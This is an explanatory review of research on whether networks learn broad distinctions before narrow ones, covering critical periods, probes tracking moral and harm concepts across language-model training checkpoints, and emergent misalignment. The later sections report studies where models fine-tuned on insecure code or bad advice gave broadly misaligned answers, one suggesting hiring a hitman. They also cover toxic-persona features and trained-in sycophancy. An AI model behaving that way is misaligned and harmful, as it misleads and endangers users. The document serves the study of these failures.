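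These results show that a network doesn't need a separate stage of training on broad labels. But image classifiers trained on class labels learn superclasses early even without superclass labels, so the results don't show that a network can learn fine distinctions without broad ones. In experiments with iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, pretraining on fine labels helped only when the label hierarchy was meaningful and the labels suited the later task.

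### When an early deficit does lasting harm

A critical period is a stretch of early development during which a temporary deprivation causes permanent damage. In the classic example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the 1960s that covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life left lasting damage to its vision. If neural networks have critical periods, their later learning must depend in some way on their early learning, though not necessarily by building on it.

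Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated a cataract by blurring the photographs of CIFAR-10. They shrank each one from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They trained a network on the blurred photographs for a varying number of epochs, then on clear ones for 160 more. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times as high as normal. In another experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but started at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, and little or none when it began after learning had levelled off.

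Networks recovered quickly, with no lasting harm, from two other early changes: upside-down photographs and shuffled class names. Both changes leave most of the structure in the data intact. An upside-down photograph still has edges and textures, and cats that are all labeled "ship" are still grouped together. These experiments therefore don't test what happens when a network doesn't learn the broad categories early.

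Pure noise did less harm than blur, even though it teaches the network nothing about photographs. If the harm came from missing a foundation, noise should have been at least as bad. Achille and colleagues suggest that blurred photographs teach the network, wrongly, that images have no fine structure. When they measured how strongly the output depended on each layer's weights, a network trained on blurred images relied mostly on its top layer. If clear images were introduced early enough, the network came to rely mostly on its middle layers instead, but after a long period of blur, introducing them hardly changed which layers it relied on.

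Blurring removes small details rather than narrow categories, so the experiment concerns the size of visual patterns more than the breadth of categories. It still counts against a simple rule that coarse information should come first, because the blurred photographs kept the large shapes, and training on them for a long time made the network worse.

Kleinman and colleagues show how a lasting effect can arise without any prerequisites, through competition. In their network with two pathways, both pathways respond to the same remaining error. With two weight layers in each and balanced starting weights, a mode's strengths a and b in the two pathways follow

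da/dt = 2a (s − a − b)

db/dt = 2b (s − a − b)

Each pathway grows in proportion to its own strength, so the ratio of a to b stays the same whenever both can learn. If s is 1 and both strengths start at 0.01, each pathway ends up supplying half of the mode when neither is blocked. If we block the second pathway for the first unit of time, the first reaches 0.07 while the second stays at 0.01. That ratio then persists, and the first pathway ends up supplying 87% of the mode. Blocking the second pathway for two units raises the first pathway's share to 97%. Blocking it after the mode is fully learned changes nothing, because there is no error left to correct.

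When the pathways are deeper, the one that is ahead also grows proportionally faster, so the gap widens after the block ends. When Kleinman and colleagues trained four-layer pathways on a hierarchical task, blocking one pathway for the first 150 epochs caused the open pathway to learn every mode. A block in the middle of training affected only the weaker modes, which the network hadn't yet learned. The early block permanently changed which pathway learned the task, but in both cases the two pathways together could still learn all of it, including the later distinctions.

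Competition can also damage later learning. In a second set of experiments, Kleinman and colleagues trained linear networks on one table, then trained them to fill in missing entries in another. The networks sometimes kept features from the first table because those features fit the visible entries of the second well enough, although they gave worse predictions for the missing ones. The problem was greater in deeper networks. *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (2025) reports a related problem, in which models that learn only some of the important features during pretraining can permanently lose others needed for new tasks. An early coarse solution could cause the same loss if it predicted the training labels well enough to remove the pressure to learn finer distinctions.

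The evidence from language models suggests more flexibility. People who begin a second language late tend to learn it less well, and *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu et al., 2024) tests whether language models show a similar effect. The results are consistent with what is already known about these models: they transfer well from one task to another but are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. In an earlier study that the paper reviews, training models on one language and then fine-tuning them on two improved their performance on the second language.

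These results can't show whether narrow word categories depend on broad ones, because a second language is not a finer version of the first. They do make it unlikely that language models have a general critical period like the one in the blurred-image experiments. Catastrophic forgetting also puts the first language at risk, whereas the usual worry is about what the model learns later.

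## Do moral concepts become finer during pretraining?

There is no good evidence yet that moral concepts become finer during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Within the first few thousand steps, a probe can distinguish sentences with morally loaded words from neutral ones. Somewhat later, though perhaps not much later, a probe can distinguish right from wrong in sentences where the difference depends on context. But researchers have not yet measured when a model starts to distinguish one kind of moral concern from another, because the studies that follow models through training compare each kind only with neutral or harmless text.

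If moral concepts develop from coarse to fine, a model would first distinguish moral content from everything else, much as Rumelhart's network first distinguished animals from plants. It would then separate kinds of moral concern, such as cruelty and cheating. Finally, it would make judgements that depend on context, for example that a lie told to protect someone differs from a lie told to humiliate them. Only the step from "moral" to "cruelty" clearly goes from a broad category to a narrower one. Context-dependent judgements also require the model to combine several words, and language models tend to learn longer patterns later whatever the subject.

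To divide moral concepts into kinds, researchers often use moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed to describe human moral judgement. The foundations in its six-part version are care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty.

### Four probes on one training run

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained linear probes on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, taken every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. The probes were trained at each checkpoint on four sets of sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical, so a probe has little to use except the difference of interest.

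The set for moral words has 240 pairs of sentences, divided equally among the six foundations. In one pair, for example, someone "betrayed" a woman in one sentence and "greeted" her in the other. The sentiment set swaps words such as "excellent" and "terrible", and the syntax set pairs correct sentences with slightly scrambled ones. The fourth set has 200 pairs in which the moral meaning depends on context. Both sentences describe the same act, such as lying to one's parents, but a milder word, such as "protect" or "humiliate", changes its moral status.

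The onset step is the first checkpoint at which a probe's accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reaches 0.70.

| Probe | Accuracy from words alone | Onset step | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Moral meaning from context | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Syntax | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

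The probe's onset seems to come earlier for obvious distinctions than for subtle ones, but the obvious ones are also easier to detect from words alone. This was measured with a simple classifier that uses no language model and sees only which words a sentence contains, not their order. Its score shows how well a probe could do by recognising individual words. Both sentences of a pair go into the same split, training or test, so the classifier can't exploit the text they share. The better it scores on a set, the earlier the probe's onset. Reblitz-Richardson therefore warns that the order of onsets tracks how easily words alone separate the data, and doesn't treat that order as evidence that the model learned to use context.

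The comparison also suggests that the earliest onset, the one for moral words, is weak evidence about whether the model has any moral category. At step 1,000 the probe for these words scored 0.76, well below the 0.86 that the simple classifier gets from the words themselves. By step 4,000 the probe scored 0.94, above the classifier.

The fixed threshold also exaggerates the gap, because the context probe had to get much closer to its final score to reach it. An accuracy of 0.70 is 43% of the way from chance to the final score for moral words, but 74% of the way for moral meaning from context. The context probe's onset also depended on how the data were split into training and test pairs. It came at step 4,000 for two of the four splits and at step 7,000 for the other two.

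### Does the model use the context?

Reblitz-Richardson's main evidence for the role of context is a transfer test. The 200 sentence pairs fall into four types, depending on whether the two sentences differ in the motive for an act, its target (bread for a hungry stranger or a wealthy one), its consequence, or someone's role (a judge frees an innocent prisoner or a guilty one). The probe is trained on three types and tested on the fourth, which has almost none of the same contrasting words. In the finished model, it averaged 0.848, close to the 0.858 it reached without holding out a type. The simple word classifier scored only 0.598 on the same test.

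The transfer score rose from 0.55 at step 0 to 0.67 at step 2,000, already above the word classifier's score. It passed 0.70 by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 0.82 around step 9,000. By this measure, the model began to represent moral meaning from context roughly when the moral-word probe overtook its own word-only baseline. The 4,000-step difference between the two onsets is therefore a poor estimate of how much longer the model took to represent moral meaning from context.

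The transfer test rules out a probe that memorised particular words, but the probe could still be responding to the meanings of single words. The simple classifier treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated, whereas a trained language model represents both as unpleasant. A probe could therefore learn to separate pleasant from unpleasant words on three types and apply this to the fourth, without combining any words. The pairs about targets are evidence against this being the full explanation, because the better act in those pairs has the less pleasant word ("hungry" instead of "wealthy"), and no type scored below 0.80. A stronger baseline would be a classifier trained on the average of the model's own word vectors, which ignores word order.

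Standard controls for such worries include holding out every pair that contains a given word and rephrasing the test sentences. Reblitz-Richardson describes these controls but did not run them, arguing that the transfer test is stricter than most of them.

Even if the model does combine the words, the result fits a progression from short patterns to long ones better than one from broad categories to narrow ones. Telling right from wrong in the context pairs requires using more than one word, but it doesn't require dividing morality into kinds. Syntax, which came last, isn't a narrower moral category either.

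### When the probe reaches its ceiling

The moral-word probe's score was about 0.95 from step 4,000 to step 36,000. The probe was saturated, meaning its score had so little room to rise that it couldn't show further change. The score would look the same even if the model learned to separate cruelty from cheating during those steps.

To detect changes hidden by the accuracy ceiling, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the model's activity and recorded the noise level at which the probe's accuracy fell below 0.6. A distinction with a wide margin should survive more noise than one with a narrow margin. The average level fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but it also depends on the size of the activity, because the same noise disturbs small numbers more than large ones. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the activity in each layer, the level changed little, from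 13.8 to 15.0. So the noise test gives no real sign that this distinction developed further.

An appendix to the same paper breaks the moral-word probe down by foundation. The probe for authority reached 100% at step 1,000, those for care and fairness at step 2,000, and the other three at step 3,000. Each had only 16 test sentences, so one sentence changes a score by about six percentage points, and each score is the best of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the apparent order to noise. The probes also don't test a finer distinction, because each compares one foundation with its own neutral sentences, so a probe for care could reach 100% in a model that doesn't distinguish cruelty from cheating.

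### Six directions that partly agree

The directions along which probes separate their classes can be more informative than the probes' accuracy. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of the six foundations on the same 37 checkpoints and measured the angles between the probes' directions. The cosine of the angle is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If each direction has a part common to all six and a part of its own, and these separate parts are at right angles to one another, the cosine is the common part's share of the squared length.

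| Step | Mean cosine between the six directions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96–0.98 |

Progressive differentiation predicts that the share common to the foundations' directions will rise and then fall. While a model is learning only to tell moral text from neutral text, every foundation moves away from neutral text in the same direction, so the common share rises. As the model learns to tell the foundations apart, more of each direction becomes specific to its foundation, and the common share shrinks.

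The linear theory's example of four living things goes through the same phases. Here the canary and the salmon stand for two foundations, and the plants stand for neutral text. The cosine between the directions from the average plant to the canary and from the average plant to the salmon starts at 0.33. It rises to 0.83 at about 1.5 units of time, when the network has half learned the animal–plant split but barely begun to separate the animals, and falls to 0.55 by the end of training.

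In that example, the fall reverses more than half of the rise, whereas in OLMo-2 it reverses less than a fifth, a drop of only 0.05. The six directions were also never close to parallel. Even at the peak, only about a third of their squared length was shared, so the model never had only a single moral direction.

Chance alone can easily produce a drop of 0.05. In an earlier run of this analysis, Reblitz-Richardson had not fixed the random numbers that set each probe's starting weights, and the mean cosine jumped between about 0.38 and 0.28 for reasons unrelated to the model. Those jumps were twice as large as the later decline. Fixing the random numbers made the curve smooth, but results from one set don't show how much the curve would change with another.

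The directions are also imprecise, since each consists of 2,048 numbers estimated from 64 sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the finished model's probes on resampled sentences, the new directions typically had a cosine of about 0.8 with the originals. Such errors make directions look less alike than they are, so a change in the errors can be mistaken for a change in the model. Suppose the true angles between the foundations stayed fixed after step 5,000, but the cosine between each estimated direction and the true one fell from 0.90 to 0.83. If the errors were independent, that alone would lower the measured average from 0.34 to 0.29.

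The early rise partly has the same explanation. At step 0 the probes perform at chance, so their directions are mostly noise and will be nearly at right angles to each other whatever the model later learns.

Noise can't explain the common part itself, though, so something does connect the six foundations in the model's activity. Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. They were as accurate as the moral probes, but the average cosine between their directions in the finished model was 0.013, compared with about 0.26 for the foundations.

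It is less clear that the connection is morality. Tense and topic don't share a broader category, so there was no reason to expect their directions to agree. Six kinds of animal or six emotions would be a fairer comparison, because each set does share one. Sentences about betrayal and cruelty are also emotionally charged, while their neutral partners mostly aren't, so the common part could mean "upsetting" as easily as "moral". Reblitz-Richardson names this as the main remaining doubt but did not run the control that would settle it, which would use emotional but non-moral sentences matched in the same way.

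The same paper also covers dilemmas, which come closest to the last stage of the path. They set two foundations against each other, as when a nurse breaks a rule to spare a dying patient pain. For each of the 15 possible pairings, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to tell dilemmas from neutral text and measured how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane formed by the two foundations involved. The average was 12%, against 4% for planes formed by foundations that were not involved. So the finished model represents a dilemma partly in terms of its components. However, most of each dilemma's direction is unrelated to any of the six foundations. Reblitz-Richardson also didn't take this measurement during training, so we can't tell from this result whether the components came first.

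### The expected middle level is missing

Moral foundations theory also groups the foundations into two categories, a middle level that a coarse-to-fine learner might reach before the individual foundations. The individualizing foundations (care, fairness and liberty) protect individuals, while the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) hold groups together.

Reblitz-Richardson did not find this grouping at any layer of the finished model. The statistical test could hardly have given a significant result, because there are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. Even if the predicted division had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10. But the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth of the ten, which is at least mild evidence against it.

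In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 finished models from four families, using five moral foundations and leaving out liberty. Loyalty and authority were very close together in all 14. But in 12 of them, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity stood apart from the rest. Reblitz-Richardson's tables for the middle and last layers of OLMo-2 partly agree, since loyalty and authority are the closest pair in both.

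Reblitz-Richardson highlights a different pairing, between care and sanctity, which a clustering method put in the same group at 10 of 16 layers. This pairing is less convincing, because sanctity is never care's nearest neighbour in the three layers for which the paper prints every cosine. The method may have joined the two because both were left over after the others had merged.

So the model may never learn the distinction between individualizing and binding foundations that a researcher might look for as an intermediate stage. The foundations themselves may not be prominent either. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered moral sentences by the activity they produced in the larger OLMo-2 7B, without using labels, the clusters barely matched the foundations (0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). If models learn stronger patterns first here too, a model could learn many differences of topic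 and phrasing among moral sentences before it learns the difference between care and fairness.

*The emergence of moral foundations in child language development* reports that individualizing foundations appear earlier than binding ones in the speech of children and their caretakers. The two groups are similarly broad, so this order isn't evidence about whether children begin with a general idea of right and wrong. What people talk about also depends on what comes up at home, just as a network's order of learning depends on exposure.

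### Seven kinds of harm

Maruyama and Pace studied a related concept, harmfulness, in the larger Olmo 3 7B. They used 39 checkpoints, from the untrained network to the finished assistant. They tested seven kinds of harmful request: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each kind, they averaged the model's activity over 1,000 harmful prompts, did the same for harmless ones, and took the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one.

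Each of the seven directions changed sharply in its similarity to a general harm direction in about the first 1,000 steps, and the similarity then stayed nearly flat for the rest of pretraining. Violence and non-violent crime were close to the general direction throughout, and privacy was far from it. If the model had learned harm in general before specific kinds of harm, the seven directions should instead have started close together and then spread.

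The seven directions also changed together. The average activity for harmless prompts shifted at the same moments, which suggests that the model was reorganising its activity as a whole. Much of the change in the directions was therefore probably not specific to harm.

This is evidence against a long, gradual refinement, but it doesn't exclude a quick one, because the kinds could have separated before step 1,000, the first checkpoint after step 0. The general direction is also a poor stand-in for a broad concept, since it comes from a balanced mixture of the seven kinds. Even if the seven directions were equally long and at right angles to each other, each would have a cosine of 0.38 with their average. Because all seven used harmless prompts from a single collection, part of their similarity may also reflect what those prompts have in common. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral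 concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, this effect raised their average cosine from 0.013 to 0.53.

### High scores before any training

Maruyama and Pace scored their directions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the untrained network, the directions for several kinds of harm already scored around 0.9.

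A direction can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones even in an untrained network, which has no concept of harm. Prompts from different collections use different words, and the network's random token vectors are enough to distinguish a text containing the word "steal" from one without it.

To reduce this effect, Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. Early scores for some kinds fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, while violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. They then tested harmful prompts against harmless versions with the same sentence structure. The untrained network scored close to chance, and scores rose fairly steadily with training. When they also rephrased the harmless versions, the high early scores returned, so the directions had been separating prompts by sentence structure as well as vocabulary.

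Wu and Wei (2026) found the same problem in many other public safety datasets, where the labels can be predicted from the words alone (*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*). On some of these datasets, a probe gets close to its maximum score after only 32 labelled examples. Such data can't show when a model learns a concept, because the score has almost no room to rise.

### Steering with early directions

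Maruyama and Pace also tested whether their directions change a model's behavior. They added directions from six checkpoints to the activity of the finished assistant, which normally refused about 31% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to make the assistant produce gibberish, and adjusting their size didn't make them useful. From around step 100,000, pretraining directions began to shift the refusal rate predictably. Directions from after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, were much more effective.

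Pushing the model towards harm made it refuse far more often, sometimes almost always, while pushing it the other way lowered refusals only slightly. Maruyama and Pace note that refusal is a proxy for harmfulness here, and that earlier work found that models represent the two separately.

Every direction was tested in the finished assistant, whose activity had been reorganised many times since the early checkpoints. A direction that worked at step 5,000 could be meaningless there, so the results don't establish that the model has no working concept of harm until step 100,000. Steering each checkpoint with its own direction would show whether the early model lacked the concept or represented it differently, but an early model has not yet learned to refuse, so the test would need to measure another behaviour.

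### What post-training changes

Maruyama and Pace's directions changed most between the end of pretraining and the first stage of post-training. The directions for privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the one for general harm in that period, but the seven kinds still had distinct directions.

Yu and colleagues compared seven pretrained models with the assistants made from them to study how post-training affects moral foundations. They derived a direction for each foundation from short scenarios, using breaches of social convention as the contrast. This is a more demanding contrast than neutral text because people also disapprove of bad manners. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven pretrained models, posts about each of the five foundations scored higher on that foundation's direction than posts about conventions did.

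The separation was modest. In a typical pretrained model, it ranged from 0.24 standard deviations for loyalty to 0.39 for authority, at whichever layer gave the best result. But it existed before post-training, and Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rewires moral structure rather than creating it.

Post-training changed the separation in different directions across models. In Llama-3.1-8B the separation for care grew by 0.35, and in Mistral-7B the separation for sanctity grew by 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B it shrank for all five foundations. Some of the shrinkage may come from the method, because Yu and colleagues made each comparison at the layer where the pretrained model had done best. The increases occurred even though this choice favours the pretrained model. In the two Llama models, post-training also made the directions more consistent. Moral posts scored below conventional ones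 in 25% to 33% of layers before post-training and in 3% to 4% after it.

Post-training sharpened some foundations in some models and blurred them in others, so these results don't show a move from coarse to fine. The comparison also uses only one snapshot from before post-training and one from after, so it can't show how the foundations formed during pretraining.

### The missing test

Researchers need to measure when a model learns to distinguish moral from neutral and when it learns to distinguish care from fairness, in a single training run and with equally difficult materials. Both contrasts could come from the same sets of three sentences. For example, a teacher gives a boy extra homework to help him catch up (neutral), to make him cry (care), or to let her own son win the prize (fairness). Each contrast would have two possible answers, so guessing would be right equally often on both.

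The hardest part is matching the word cues across the two contrasts. If single words identify moral sentences with 86% accuracy but separate care from fairness with only 60%, the broad distinction will seem to be learned first even in a model that learns both together. Wu and Wei addressed this kind of problem when generating pairs of harmful and harmless requests. They tracked words that repeatedly appeared on one side and had later pairs use them on the other. They also paired the same content with two different rules, only one of which it broke, so that the content alone couldn't reveal the answer. The researcher would then check that a word-only classifier does equally badly on both contrasts. A second baseline, built from averaged word vectors, would detect probes that rely on the meaning of single words.

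A probe needs far more examples for materials this difficult. Wu and Wei measured how a probe's error falls as the number of labels grows, using true and false statements that differ only in the answer. By their formula, 64 labelled sentences, as many as each foundation had in OLMo-2, would take a probe on a model of that size only 2% to 16% of the way from chance to its best possible score, depending on the model family. With 10,000 labels, it would get 78% to 97% of the way. These figures are for a probe that reads every layer; a simpler one needs fewer labels but can end up less accurate. With too few labels, the harder distinction would appear late because the probe was badly trained, even if the model had already learned it.

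The checkpoints also have to be closer together. Suppose moral concepts show the 1.4-fold delay that word co-occurrence predicts for birds and fish. A model that separates moral from neutral text at step 600 would then separate care from fairness at step 840. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, both distinctions would first appear at step 1,000. Checkpoints spaced as closely as Jian and Manning's for GPT-2 would show the delay.

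Two controls would help interpret the results. Measuring when the model learns to separate animals from plants and birds from fish in the same run would show whether the method can detect a coarse-first order where the theory predicts one. Counting how often the training text mentions each kind of wrong would show whether the order of learning simply follows that frequency.

Moral concepts could become either finer or broader during pretraining. Stories about cruelty and reports of fraud involve different people, places and vocabulary, so a model might well separate the two as topics before it represents what makes both of them wrong. Its moral concepts would then start out narrow and become broader.

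## Does fine-tuning shift broad values more readily than narrow ones?

Sometimes it does. A language model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, looks like a preference for coarse changes over fine ones. But it probably arises because pretraining has already made a broad change easy, whatever order the model learned its concepts in. In fine-tuning runs on insecure code, the narrow behaviour usually appears before the broad one. (These studies measure answers, so "values" here means general tendencies in behaviour.)

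### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. On new requests, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. One answer advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. A preprint first described the effect in February 2025, and *Nature* published the extended study, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in January 2026.

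According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. Answers that scored below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned, and the team excluded those that scored below 50 for coherence. The misalignment rate also depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% rate comes from eight questions the team selected afterwards, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions it had registered in advance.

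Three control models did not show similar behaviour. One learned from secure code and another from examples of complying with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data had asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class. The third result shows that insecure code alone doesn't cause the effect, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers does.

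The effect is real but varies with the model and the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs on insecure code. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12, though partly because such advice is closer to the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety.

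Low rates of misaligned answers are hard to interpret because harmless data can also produce them. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 5.9% of coherent responses after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rate, 4.0%, after training a small model on insecure code.

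### Is the broad solution easier?

A model trained on examples of insecure code can fit them equally well by becoming harmful only when it writes code or by becoming harmful in general. Soligo and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Kaczér and colleagues, compared the two solutions. They obtained the narrow one by adding a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions. The broad solution was easier, as measured by how much the weights had to change. It was also more stable, since a model that had learned the narrow solution became broadly misaligned after a little more training without the penalty.

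Kaczér and colleagues tested a similar penalty on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. They minimised

L = L_data + λ KL

where L_data is the usual prediction error, KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original's, and λ (here 0.1) sets the strength of the penalty. They also tried mixing in 5% ordinary, harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models predicted them badly.

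| Training data | Broad misalignment: no defence / penalty / mixed data | Narrow misbehaviour: no defence / penalty / mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% / 0.4% / 0.3% | 51.6% / 25.7% / 52.8% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% / 2.2% / 0.8% | 22.7% / 8.7% / 21.7% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% / 1.6% / 1.5% | 51.7% / 35.8% / 52.4% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% / 2.0% / 1.3% | 16.8% / 6.6% / 18.2% |

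The penalty suppressed both the narrow and the broad behaviour, whereas the mixed data suppressed only the broad one. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern holds for all four datasets. So the model can easily learn the narrow solution once a few examples contradict the broad one. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains no such examples, so the model can learn whichever solution requires less change.

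Changing the learning-rate schedule may not be enough to make a model learn a narrow solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the learning rate to push the model towards a different solution. No schedule clearly improved behaviour on other topics without increasing training error. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, so it shows only that the broad solution does not depend on one particular schedule.

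"Stable" here means more stable than the narrow solution, not permanent. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, brought a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal with 35 small training steps on secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) urges caution about such quick recoveries, because in its experiments the speed came largely from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

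### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues also looked for what fine-tuning changes inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activity as it processed pretraining text. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity grew most after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and added each feature's direction to the original model's activity.

The feature with the strongest effect responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This suggests how fine-tuning on a narrow task could cause broad misalignment. A model needs some representation of villains to predict what they will say. Strengthening that representation lowers the error in fine-tuning by making bad code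 or bad advice more likely, but it could also make the model behave badly in other settings.

Reinforcement learning gives further evidence that the model already has such a representation. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers in one subject, it became broadly misaligned. A reward, a single number per answer, carries much less information than a written example, so the rewards are unlikely to have created a general tendency to misbehave from nothing.

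In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features that had also grown during fine-tuning almost never had this effect. Among a million web documents, those that most strongly activated the harmful features included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did, so the form of the text matters as well as its content.

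Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that models take on a general evil persona. In one Olmo model, the direction that separated misaligned from normal activity after training on bad medical advice was similar to the one after training on bad financial advice (cosine 0.77), but nearly orthogonal to the one after training on insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, but kept the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average.

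In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour across 8 models and 13 datasets. Models that misbehaved at similar overall rates often did so in quite different ways. These results are evidence against a single direction for all misalignment. They are compatible with persona features, since Wang and colleagues found ten such features with different effects. They also fit the separate directions for different kinds of harm that Maruyama and Pace found during pretraining. Fine-tuning that seems to cause one broad change may therefore cause several changes of intermediate breadth.

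### Already strong, or learned first?

If fine-tuning followed progressive differentiation, a model would first become harmful in general and later only in code, much as the linear network briefly predicts that salmon can fly. Under the persona account, the harm need not develop in that order. If the broad direction is already strong after pretraining, fine-tuning can use it regardless of when the model learned it.

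The example of four living things shows that the order in which a network learns distinctions is separate from how widely it generalizes a later lesson. Suppose a fully trained network learns a new property of the canary by changing only its output weights. The table shows how strongly the network extends that property to the other items, on a scale where the canary has a strength of 1.

| Starting weights | Original order of learning | Spread to salmon | Spread to oak |
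|---|---|---|---|
| Small and balanced | Broad split first | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Second layer much larger (k = −10) | All splits nearly together | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| First layer much larger (k = 10) | All splits nearly together | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The new property spreads most in one of the two networks that learned without stages and least in the other. How far it spreads depends on how similar the finished representations are, so broad generalisation after fine-tuning is not evidence that the network learned the broad concept first.

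Language models seem to follow the same rule. Li and colleagues used the original model's activity to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because it uses the best layer and averages over groups of up to 20 prompts. Zhang and colleagues used activity recorded before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions.

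Changing the starting model gives stronger evidence. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned models under different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Behaviour learned under a prompt tended to appear only under that prompt if it put the model in a state far from its default. In Qwen3-4B, this distance correlated at 0.72 with how narrowly the behaviour generalised.

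They then trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt the way it responded by default, and afterward taught it sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) under that prompt. The difference in sycophancy between the playful prompt and other prompts fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points. The sycophancy data had not changed, so the model's starting state caused the wider spread to other prompts. However, the experiment concerns contexts, not moral categories of different breadth.

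A more direct test would be to fine-tune models that learned their concepts in different orders but reached similar representations. The new behaviour should spread equally far in each model if only the strength of the broad direction matters, but not if the learning order also has an effect. Fine-tuning successive pretraining checkpoints on the same data would show whether the behaviour spreads further when the broad direction is stronger.

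### Which behaviour appears first?

Betley and colleagues tested several fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every 10 steps. Before step 40, the models trained on insecure code began to write different code from those trained on secure code. They became more likely than the secure-code models to choose misaligned answers only after about step 40. This likelihood kept rising, then levelled off when training continued beyond one pass through the data. It did not fall back, although the coarse-first account predicts that it would.

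Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar order in their open models. On average, a model had made 93% of its progress at writing insecure code by the last checkpoint before broad misalignment became detectable. In five of seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the coding progress. Betley and colleagues doubted that early stopping would work, because their model's coding skill was still improving when misalignment began.

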